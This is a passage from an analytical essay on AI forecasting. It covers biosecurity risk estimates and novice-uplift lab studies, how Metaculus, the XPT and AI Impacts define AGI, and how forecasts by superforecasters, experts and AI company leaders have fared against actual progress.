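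In the influenza scenario, two safeguards brought the forecast back down to 0.4 percent. AI companies would have to protect their models against jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's restrictions, and sellers of synthetic genetic material would have to screen customers and orders. The term "safeguards" can also be vague. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its classifiers had not covered some contractors' conversations for eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The gap involved paid contractors rather than the general public, but outsiders who heard in May 2025 that the protections were active had no way of knowing about it.

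The risk forecasts are almost impossible to score. At 1.5 percent a year, such an epidemic would happen about once in 67 years, and at 0.3 percent about once in 333. If none happens in 2028, the two forecasts get Brier scores of about 0.0002 and 0.00001, both nearly perfect. The difference in risk still matters to governments, because an extra 1.2 percentage points means at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year.

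### From test scores to laboratory work

A high VCT score shows that a model can answer difficult questions about experiments, but not that a beginner with the model could carry one out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether beginners could do so, using 153 participants with little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without human guidance on tasks that modelled the steps of producing a virus. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off.

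Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. Chance could easily have produced this difference. The people with AI got further on most of the intermediate steps, and in a later analysis of all the tasks, AI made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely, or about that, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

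AI helped much more with work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. The paper describes them as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and their accuracy was about three and a half times as high. The claim that AI helps novices with biology is therefore well supported for questions answered on a computer, but only weakly supported for laboratory work.

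*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) asked 77 people to predict, before the laboratory results were known, how many participants would complete the core tasks.

| Median prediction | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30 percent | 40 percent |
| All 77 forecasters | 12 percent | 27 percent |
| Superforecasters | 8 percent | 16 percent |
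| Actual result | 6.6 percent | 5.2 percent |

Forecasters in the first FRI study expected AI to take longer to pass a test than it did. In this study, they overestimated how much AI would help people do laboratory work, and the virologists, who knew the most about laboratories, were the least accurate.

These forecasters also gave a median risk of 0.3 percent for a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, even though AI had by then matched the top virologists. Their estimate did not show the jump to 1.5 percent that the first group had predicted. The definition was slightly broader than in the first study because it included outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage, which should if anything have raised the estimate. The second group consisted of different people, and they may have thought the test mattered less, trusted the safeguards companies had added since, or not known about o3's result.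 After learning the results of the laboratory trial, 65 of them forecast again, and their median fell to 0.2 percent.

That small reduction seems about right, because the trial used models that are now more than a year old and tested only novices. Anthropic's greatest concern about Mythos 5 is the help it could give to expert teams. The forecasters would raise their estimate to 0.7 percent if a repeat with newer models found that 25 percent of people with AI succeeded, compared with 5 percent of people without it. However, they expected only 7 percent of people with AI to succeed in a 2026 repeat.

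An effect that small would be hard to detect. Researchers would need about 430 people in each group, more than five times as many as in the 2025 trial, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that AI had doubled the success rate from 5 to 10 percent. Few companies could run an eight-week laboratory study of that size before every release, which is one reason they rely on benchmarks and expert judgement and often cannot rule a capability out.

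## How forecasting questions turn vague terms into tests

FRI could base its virology question on an existing test, but anyone who writes a forecasting question about AGI has to invent a test or choose a judge. Some predictions do neither. The *State of AI Report 2026*, by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its list of nine predictions with "AGI 2027" without defining AGI. Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that Benaich is otherwise a careful scorer. He counted only two of the previous year's ten predictions as fully right, and he judges a prediction with several conditions on every condition.

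### Metaculus's two questions about general AI

The best-known attempts to define AGI for forecasters are on Metaculus, a website that collects and scores predictions. Anthony Aguirre (2020), one of its founders, opened one question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, in January 2020. A harder question about "general AI" followed later that year. Each lists four things a single system must be able to do.

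| Question | What the system must do | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | Pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Disputed |
| Weakly general AI | Score at least 90 percent on a robust set of Winograd schemas | Met |
| Weakly general AI | Reach the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics, working from images of the pages | Met |
| Weakly general AI | Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play | Apparently not met |
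| General AI | Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test that includes images and audio | No accepted demonstration |
| General AI | Assemble a 1:8 scale model Ferrari, or the equivalent, from written instructions | No accepted demonstration |
| General AI | Average at least 90 percent on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects | Met |
| General AI | Solve at least 90 percent of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, on the first try | Probably within reach |

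AI models passed the exam items quickly. A Winograd schema is a sentence that takes common sense to understand, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", where the reader must work out what "it" refers to. In 2023, Google reported a score of about 91 percent on a hard set of these. The same year, GPT-4 scored 700 in SAT mathematics, above the 600 listed in the question as the 75th percentile for 2016. Leading models passed 90 percent on MMLU in 2024. AI companies now rarely report APPS scores, and if a model scored below 90 percent today, faulty tests might be the reason, as happened with SWE-bench Verified.

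People disagree about the Turing test, in which human judges talk to a machine and a person and try to tell which is which. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the business professor Ethan Mollick counted three of the four "weakly general" items as met, all but the Atari game. He credited GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test. In a 2025 experiment, judges took it for the human 73 percent of the time after five-minute text conversations. But Metaculus's administrators had decided that the test must be adversarial, with well-informed judges who try to expose the machine. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that this requirement makes the Turing test the hardest of the four items.

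The item is also out of date because the Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest, was last held in 2019. Whoever settles the question has to imagine what its judges would have decided. A judge can also expose most commercial chatbots by asking for something their developers forbid. A model that refuses would fail because of its safety training, whatever its abilities.

The *Montezuma's Revenge* item is awkward for a different reason. Specialised programs beat the game years ago, but with far more than 100 hours of practice, so the item tests how fast a general system learns. That is reasonable to test, but an AI company has little commercial reason to try its best model on a game from 1984, and the question can't be resolved until somebody does.

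Even these detailed rules could let a developer's claim settle the question without a public test. Manifold, a prediction market that runs mainly on play money, reproduces the general AI question in *When will the first general AI system be devised*. In that version, the question can resolve through a demonstration, a "confident credible statement" by the developers that their system meets the criteria, or a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts he chooses. If the developers' statement settles it, the outcome again depends on how loosely they use words.

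### How the Metaculus dates moved

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | | 2055 |
| October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| February 2026 | | April 2033 |
| Second half of 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

These are the community's median dates. The earliest comes from *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), the February 2026 one from Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*, and the latest two from Metaculus itself.

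The forecast dates for both questions have come much closer since 2022. For the easier question, on weakly general AI, The Decoder once reported a community date of January 2026, down from October 2042 about a year earlier. The date was October 18, 2025 when a Manifold user created *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* Both of those dates passed without the question resolving, although AI was earning gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad by then. The likely reason is that the last items on the list have little to do with what AI companies were working on, though the dates alone would suggest that forecasters had expected too much of AI.

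Metaculus also asks how long after weakly general AI the first superintelligent AI will appear. The median answer is 28 months. Adding that to the median date for weakly general AI, September 2027, gives January 2030, ten months before the median date for a general AI that can assemble a model car. A planner who combined the medians this way would expect superintelligence before general intelligence. But perhaps no individual forecaster believes this, because different people answered the three questions and medians don't add up exactly.

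### Asking Nick Bostrom

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran in 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, used a named judge instead. It asked whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm by a given year that AGI exists. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance by 2030 and domain experts gave it 9 percent.

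The 9 percent figure deserves less weight than it usually gets because it is the median of five people's answers (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). The median among all the experts who answered, including specialists in other risks, was 3 percent.

No developer can train a model to pass the Bostrom test, and Bostrom can take into account abilities that nobody thought of in 2022. But the forecasts depend partly on how people expect Bostrom to judge. Suppose two forecasters both see an 18 percent chance that AI will do most remote work by 2030. If one thinks there is a 1 in 2 chance that Bostrom would call that AGI, and the other thinks the chance is 1 in 18, they will answer 9 percent and 1 percent even though they expect the same progress in AI. The question also covered 2050 and 2100. Superforecasters gave 75 percent for 2100, when Bostrom would be 127,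 so most of them presumably had a successor in mind or weren't thinking about Bostrom at all.

The same tournament shows how much the definition matters to a single group of forecasters.

| What superforecasters predicted | Median answer |
|---|---|
| One AI system passes four tests similar to Metaculus's | 2060 |
| Bostrom affirms AGI | 20.5 percent by 2050, 75 percent by 2100 |
| Cheap AI can fully replace human labour, or transforms the economy as much | 13 percent by 2070 |
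| World output in some year is more than 15 percent above its previous peak | 3.8 percent by 2070 |

A straight line between the two Bostrom forecasts gives about 42 percent for 2070, more than three times the chance the group gave to AI that can replace human labour. The two sets of answers are not fully comparable, because the 13 and 3.8 percent come from a survey after the tournament, without its rewards for accuracy or its teamwork. Some of the survey answers were also careless. The superforecasters gave 15 percent growth a lower chance by 2100 (3 percent) than by 2070.

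### All tasks or all occupations

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has found that wording has an even larger effect on AI researchers' forecasts. It asks people who have published at leading AI conferences when machines will match humans, and it words the question in two ways. In one version, it asks when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". In the other, which follows questions about particular jobs, it asks when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people.

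| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Each year is when the combined forecast reaches 50 percent. The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents, and Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) published its results in a journal.

The second date should be no later than the first, but it is later. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. Differences between respondents can't explain the gap, because the survey assigns people to versions of a question at random. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, it does this partly to catch effects like this one.

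In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander thinks most respondents have no settled view and produce one on the spot. Someone who works on computer vision may never have thought about when machines will do everything, so small changes in wording can have large effects. The 2022 results support this. Over six years of rapid progress, the forecast date for machines doing every task moved one year earlier, while the date for machines doing every occupation moved 26 years later. That is hard to explain if both forecasts reflected a considered view of the technology. Wording can matter even more when people judge a tiny probability. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) cites a study by the institute in which the median estimate of the risk of human extinction by 2100 was 5 percent when people answered in percentages, and about 750,000 times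 lower when they answered in the form "1 in X" and were shown examples of other unlikely events.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. They interpret the occupations question as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. On that interpretation, the surveyed researchers were consistent and expected society to take decades to adopt machines that already worked. But the question is about what machines "could be built" to do, and the survey's instructions were to consider feasibility, not adoption. Their interpretation can be right only if many respondents ignored those instructions.

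The preceding questions may also matter. Someone who has just estimated when AI will replace surgeons and AI researchers has particular difficulties in mind, which are easy to overlook when thinking about "every task" in the abstract. Also, only the tasks question tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Neither difference looks big enough to explain the 69-year gap by itself. Alexander's explanation fits the evidence best, but a survey that gave each respondent both questions and asked them to explain any gap would be a better test.

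Of the two dates, 2047 gets nearly all the attention, but a forecaster who quotes it alone as the view of AI researchers leaves out 2116. In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, Grace (2022) acknowledged that the headline date in that survey was biased because it left out the "conceptually similar" answers about occupations.

The newest published survey is AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*, from 2024. As its title indicates, expectations moved earlier again. Respondents answered before AI proved the local smoothing conjecture or wrote most of Anthropic's code.

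### An average that describes neither event

AI Impacts at least knows which question each person answered, but when a question uses "AGI" without defining it, nobody knows which event each person had in mind. Suppose 100 people forecast the chance of AGI by 2030. Fifty take it to mean AI that does most office tasks under supervision, and give 70 percent. The other fifty take it to mean AI that could replace any worker, and give 10 percent. The average is 40 percent, which no one forecast for either event.

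If you asked all 100 forecasters about both events, they might all give a 70 percent chance to supervised office work and a 10 percent chance to replacing any worker. But a journalist who saw only the original answers would report that forecasters were deeply divided.

The 40 percent average does badly however the question resolves. Suppose that by 2030 AI does most office tasks but can't replace every worker. If the judge adopts the weak reading, the average gets a Brier score of 0.36 (lower is better), against 0.09 for the people who gave 70 percent. If the judge adopts the strong reading, the average gets 0.16, against 0.01 for those who gave 10 percent. A government that used the average to prepare for AI that could replace any worker would be using four times the probability that forecasters gave under the strong reading.

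The average can also move when nobody has changed their mind about the technology. If a company launches an office assistant and calls it AGI, ten people might switch to the weak reading, raising the average to 46 percent. The median can be even less stable, because one person switching readings can move it by 60 points. With 101 forecasters split 51 to 50, the median is 70 percent if most use the weak reading and 10 percent if most use the strong one.

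Clearer questions would not remove all the disagreement, though. Sarma and colleagues conclude that definitions explain some of it, but that people in the same organisation with similar training and the same data still reach very different conclusions.

### Exact tests and loose ones

A system can pass an exact test without having the capability people care about. A developer could train one model on Winograd schemas, SAT problems and *Montezuma's Revenge*, and it would satisfy three of Aguirre's items without being much use for anything else. His question also requires a unified system that can explain its answers and describe what it sees in the game, but a developer could train a model to do that too. In Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders put a 76 percent chance on the market's creator being unwilling to call the winning system AGI, though so little money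 was at stake that this is weak evidence.

The test can also be too strict. An AI system that could do all of a laboratory's research, but could not control a robot well enough to assemble a toy Ferrari, would not count as general AI on Metaculus. Its research ability would matter much more than its assembly skills to someone forecasting the risks of AI that speeds up its own development.

Loose questions avoid both problems and leave the answer to a judge. The Manifold market on weak AGI by the end of 2025 was to resolve based on what "industry experts" agreed. One trader wanted to bet but refused these terms on the grounds that industry experts are biased. Some of those experts worked for a company that stood to gain from declaring AGI under its old contract with Microsoft.

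It helps to choose the judges in advance and give them a definition. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a question for its standing panel of experts and superforecasters. AGI exists when more than half the panel agrees that a commercial AI system meets two conditions:

- It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation.
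- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

This definition is much better than "most economically valuable work" because it specifies how skilled the people are, how many tasks count and what the system may cost. No one could test every occupation, so the panel still has to use its judgement. In a footnote to the same post, FRI itself summarises AGI as beating "top human performance" on the "vast majority" of such tasks, which is a different standard.

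The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that the panel would agree AGI exists before 2100, and a median year of 2050 if so. So 2050 is the halfway point only among futures where AGI arrives this century. The overall chance reaches 50 percent in the year by which 62.5 percent of those futures have AGI (0.5 divided by 0.8). The experts gave 2065 for 75 percent, so interpolating puts the overall median at roughly 2057.

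A forecast of what a panel will say can also be mistaken for a probability. In an earlier round, FRI asked what share of panellists would eventually say that AI had progressed rapidly, and reported the average answer, 23 percent, as if it were the chance of rapid progress. But the average would also be 23 percent if everyone were certain that exactly 23 percent of the panel would say so, and the chance of a majority saying so would then be zero. FRI corrected its report after critics pointed this out.

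Defining AGI by its components leaves less for a forecasting question's judge to decide. In October 2025, a group led by Dan Hendrycks defined AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divided this into ten equally weighted abilities, taken from a psychological theory of human intelligence. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 a little under 60, and both got zero for storing new long-term memories. The breakdown is more useful than the total, because a system with full marks on everything except memory would be "90 percent AGI" and might still be very bad at any job that requires remembering the previous week. The equal weights are also a choice, and the theory describes people, in whom these abilities tend to be correlated.

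Forecasting questions can avoid a vague term altogether. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without any AI. This definition is close to what matters for AI risk and doesn't depend on a benchmark that could go out of date. But no company will face that choice, so outsiders would have to guess what it would prefer.

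AI's effects are easier to observe than its capabilities. The XPT included questions on employment in rich countries and software's share of the American economy in 2030, which official statistics will settle however AGI is defined. Metaculus has similar questions about conditions "five years after AGI". In one, only 28 forecasters made predictions, and together they put the share of Americans in work at about 40 percent, compared with roughly 60 percent in recent years. These questions still depend on the definition of AGI, because nobody can tell which year's employment figure to check until somebody decides when AGI arrived.

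Measured effects, such as changes in employment, also have causes other than AI, including recessions and ageing populations, and they can come late. A model could help a skilled team build a weapon years before the model affects the employment figures, so effects are more useful for forecasting AI's economic impact than for warning of a catastrophe.

The most practical remedy for vague terms in risk forecasts is a set of separate questions. Suppose each of four abilities has a 90 percent chance of arriving by 2028. The chance that all four do is 66 percent if they are independent and 90 percent if they always arrive together. A single question about all four doesn't show the chance of each or how they are related. Four separate questions would have shown by 2023 that AI could pass the exams, and the Atari game would have delayed only its own question. A set could ask about the panel's definition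 of AGI, the share of AI research done without human help, and the success rate of novices in a laboratory. Forecasters would still have to decide how much each one matters to the risk, but they would no longer have to guess which of them "AGI" meant.

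## How accurate forecasts of AI progress have been

Enough forecasting questions about AI have resolved since 2022 to compare predictions by superforecasters, AI researchers, enthusiasts and the public with what happened. Most of these forecasters expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. The errors varied a lot between groups and questions, and a few forecasts overestimated the pace of progress.

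### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which included the question about Nick Bostrom and AGI, ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 superforecasters and experts forecast and debated in four stages. Hadshar explains that the organisers rewarded persuasive reasoning as well as accuracy.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) calculated the probability each group had assigned to the results AI achieved on four tests.

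| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3 percent | 21.4 percent |
| MMLU exam questions | 7.2 percent | 25 percent |
| QuALITY, questions about long passages of text | 20.1 percent | 43.5 percent |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3 percent | 8.6 percent |
| Average | 9.7 percent | 24.6 percent |

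On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' 2.3 percent gives a Brier score of 0.95 and the experts' 8.6 percent gives 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible. The scores are close because both groups gave a low probability to something that happened. But the experts' probability was 3.7 times as high as the superforecasters', an advantage of 1.9 bits under a logarithmic score.

These scores are harsh because forecasters were asked for a year and their forecasts were scored at the year the event happened. Anyone who gave a gold medal by 2025 a 2.3 percent chance gave one by 2024 at most the same chance, and the forecast for 2024 scores almost perfectly.

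The benchmark percentages presumably show the probability each group gave to a score at least as high as the actual one. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 50 percent on this measure, because half of all results would land above the forecaster's median and half below. The groups' figures should therefore be compared with 50 percent, not 100. The superforecasters' 9.7 percent is still far too low, while the experts' 24.6 percent is a smaller error.

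Across the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate, and chance could explain the difference. One reason may be that the experts expected faster progress in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Experts expected machines to capture 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual total was 0.01 million.

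Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. FRI points out that many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such rules. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat trend extrapolation. FRI's comparison group of educated members of the public did far worse, at about the third percentile of participants.

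FRI had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose views on existential risk to trust, but it found almost no correlation between accuracy and those views. The experts' more accurate forecasts of AI benchmarks therefore do little to show whether they are right about the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. The test was weak, though, because it covered only three years and many of the questions had nothing to do with AI.

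### A survey of forecasts for 2025

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked its readers and followers to forecast the year in AI, and 421 people did. Epoch AI describes most of them as fairly junior AI professionals. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, making them much more bullish than the researchers AI Impacts surveys. Respondents could also give an 80 percent interval, a range they thought had an 80 percent chance of containing the result.

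| Question | Latest value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result | 80 percent intervals that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87 percent |
| SWE-bench Verified, programming | 55 percent | 88 percent | 80.9 percent | 87 percent |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35 percent | 62 percent | 82 percent | 70 percent |
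| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5 percent | 60 percent | 72.6 percent | 86 percent |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2 percent | 40 percent | 40.7 percent | 77 percent |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58 percent |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4 percent | 2 percent | About 0.6 percent | 73 percent |

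Epoch revised the OSWorld result upwards after publishing its analysis, so the interval figure for that benchmark may be slightly out of date.

The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. Respondents were too cautious about Cybench and OSWorld, and too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified. If OpenAI's later audit was right that models could not pass about 16 percent of the SWE-bench Verified problems without having seen the answers, the median forecast of 88 percent was unattainable from the start. Epoch had doubted that flawed problems held scores down that much, because models had collectively solved 87 percent of the problems. But OpenAI found that some models had seen the answers.

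Forecasts for FrontierMath were accurate partly because OpenAI announced a score of about 25 percent for o3 while the survey was open. The median forecast was roughly 30 percent below the eventual result before the announcement and about 10 percent above it afterwards. The announcement made the median forecast more accurate even though the version of o3 that customers got scored much lower than the announced figure.

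The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. Respondents gave a 60 percent chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65 percent for acting autonomously, and 30 percent for biological and similar weapons. All three ratings went up. Their average Brier score was 0.26, about what they would have scored by answering 50 percent every time. A fourth question, on persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped the category.

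OpenAI's ratings are hard to forecast because respondents have to predict both what the models can do and how OpenAI will classify them. OpenAI gave its first High rating in biology as a precaution, so a respondent who answered 30 percent could have judged the models correctly but underestimated how cautious OpenAI would be.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has produced forecasts about once a month since the summer of 2025. The panel has more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters, according to FRI's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, and FRI also surveys the public. The experts include computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy researchers. Unlike the AI Digest's respondents, the experts did not simply volunteer after seeing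 a newsletter, but their early forecasts were less accurate than those of the AI Digest's respondents.

The clearest case is the FrontierMath benchmark. The writer Benjamin Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and forecast that AI would score 32 percent by the end of 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that most panellists expected a lower score. AI reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. Several months before Todd made his forecast, the AI Digest's respondents had forecast 40 percent for the end of 2025, a higher score than his and a year sooner.

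Experts also underestimated progress in programming. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports forecasts, collected in November and December 2025, of the top score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The median expert forecast was 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed.

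The apparent five years of progress in a few weeks comes from a set of only 15 problems, as a reader of FRI's post noticed. GPT-5.2 solved five of them. Each of the four best earlier models had solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. Going from one problem to five is a real improvement, but a forecaster should not infer much from a difference of four problems.

In April and May 2026, FRI asked experts, superforecasters and the public to forecast METR's time horizon at an 80 percent success rate. The best model's horizon was then 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the public 3. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. More than four fifths of the rise the median expert expected by December had already happened. Todd had forecast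 six hours, and in October he thought his forecast was on track.

In that survey, superforecasters no longer predicted the slowest progress. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that they expected AI to reach an 80 percent horizon of eight hours by 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. Since the previous summer, superforecasters had also raised their estimate of AI's overall impact by 2040 about twice as much as experts had. They had started with lower estimates but seem to have learned faster from their errors.

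Superforecasters expected AI to beat them at forecasting sooner than experts or the public did. ForecastBench is a benchmark that compares AI systems' forecasts with those of superforecasters. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* gives median predicted dates of 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. By July 2026, the best systems had probably matched superforecasters on the benchmark, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

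The question may still be open, since matching superforecasters falls short of beating them. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes that they have even been matched. It objects that the human scores come from 2024 and leave out teamwork and updating, both essential to how superforecasters normally work. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but the objection is reasonable. FRI planned a new round with superforecasters for this autumn.

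### Mathematics

Forecasters made their largest errors about mathematics. In its 2024 survey, AI Impacts asked AI researchers when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. According to Todd, the median answer was about 2054.

AI solved one of the Millennium problems in September 2026, when OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids flow. On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used internal Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem (djbinder, 2026, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*). The researchers had expected to wait about 29 years for a solution, but the first came in less than two.

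According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts answered a similar question in August and September 2025, estimating the chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem or "substantially assist" in solving one. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gives their median estimate for 2040 as 60 percent. Sarma and colleagues note that a quarter of the experts gave at least 81 percent and another quarter gave 30 percent or less.

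A forecast of 60 percent by 2040 scores 0.16 now that the event has happened, which is respectable, but the forecast covered fifteen years and the event took only one. Todd's own forecast, a 7 percent chance by December 2027, scores 0.86. Someone could have held both views at once and, because the deadlines differ, received a good score for one and a terrible score for the other.

A stricter question can stay open long after the event. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires an AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed mathematics journal to publish the proof. In June 2026, its 17 forecasters had a median date of December 2035. Alpöge worked with Claude, so the Riemann proof might not count as independent, and journals can take years to publish a long proof. If the question resolves in 2029, the recorded error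 will be about six years, although the median date was nine years after the first solution.

A few people did predict it. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, made such a forecast, which the AI critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) described month by month how AI might automate its own research and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. Many readers considered the forecast extreme. Kokotajlo and his colleagues thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were later because they found long delays more plausible than a much earlier arrival.

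The scenario *AI 2027* included many numbers so that its accuracy could be checked. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that real progress in 2025 was about 65 percent as fast as in the scenario, which Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised to about 75 percent. By August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the figure at 70 to 90 percent.

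If progress runs at 65 percent of the scenario's pace, an event it placed in January 2027, 21 months after publication, would happen around December 2027. At 70 to 90 percent, the event would happen between March and October 2027. The scenario was too fast, but most other forecasts were too slow by a much larger margin.

The total depends on how you combine the predictions. The 65 percent figure comes from averaging over categories such as benchmarks and computing power. Averaging over individual predictions gives 75 percent, and their median is 84 percent. The individual results also vary a lot. The scenario predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5 percent. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, rather than in June as predicted. But OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion at the end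 of the year, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion.

The accuracy of the time horizon forecast depends on which version is used. Progress on METR's 80 percent horizon was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the model behind the scenario, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the graph the group originally published, which contained an error.

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions, which is a reason for caution, though they published every prediction and outcome in a spreadsheet. Their more lenient grades for descriptive predictions are harder to check. They judged it "fairly accurate" that AI systems in 2025 would function more like employees. AI Forecast Ledger, a site that tracks bold predictions, judged the forecast that AI agents would "join the workforce" in 2025 a miss in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). Both verdicts are about roughly the same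 software, and the forecasts are worded loosely enough to allow either.

By November 2026, even this group was surprised by how fast AI was improving. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times, based on METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace and its guess that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. The scenario did not reach that level until five months later. In August, they had given this less than a 4 percent chance, even in their most aggressive forecast. METR's estimate is rough, and METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. At the bottom of that range, AI would be speeding up progress by only about 1.24 times, and the group would have had much less reason to revise its dates.

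### Did company leaders forecast best?

Todd compared the forecasts of several groups with the 18 months of progress up to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. Todd suggests that readers would have done well to assume that anything leaders said was six months away would take six to 18 months.

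Amodei's prediction about code fits this rule because it probably came true at Anthropic within 18 months. OpenAI's research intern also fits if we accept the weak reading.

However, the result depends on which predictions the scorer picks. AI Forecast Ledger collects the "loudest" public predictions and had settled five of them by September 2026. Only one came true, the gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. The four misses included Amodei's prediction about code and Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five predictions are a very small sample, and selecting loud ones favours extreme claims. The site also treats a prediction that comes true a year late as a complete miss, while Todd's rule gives it partial credit, so Amodei's prediction can count in leaders' favour on Todd's scorecard despite being a miss on the Ledger.

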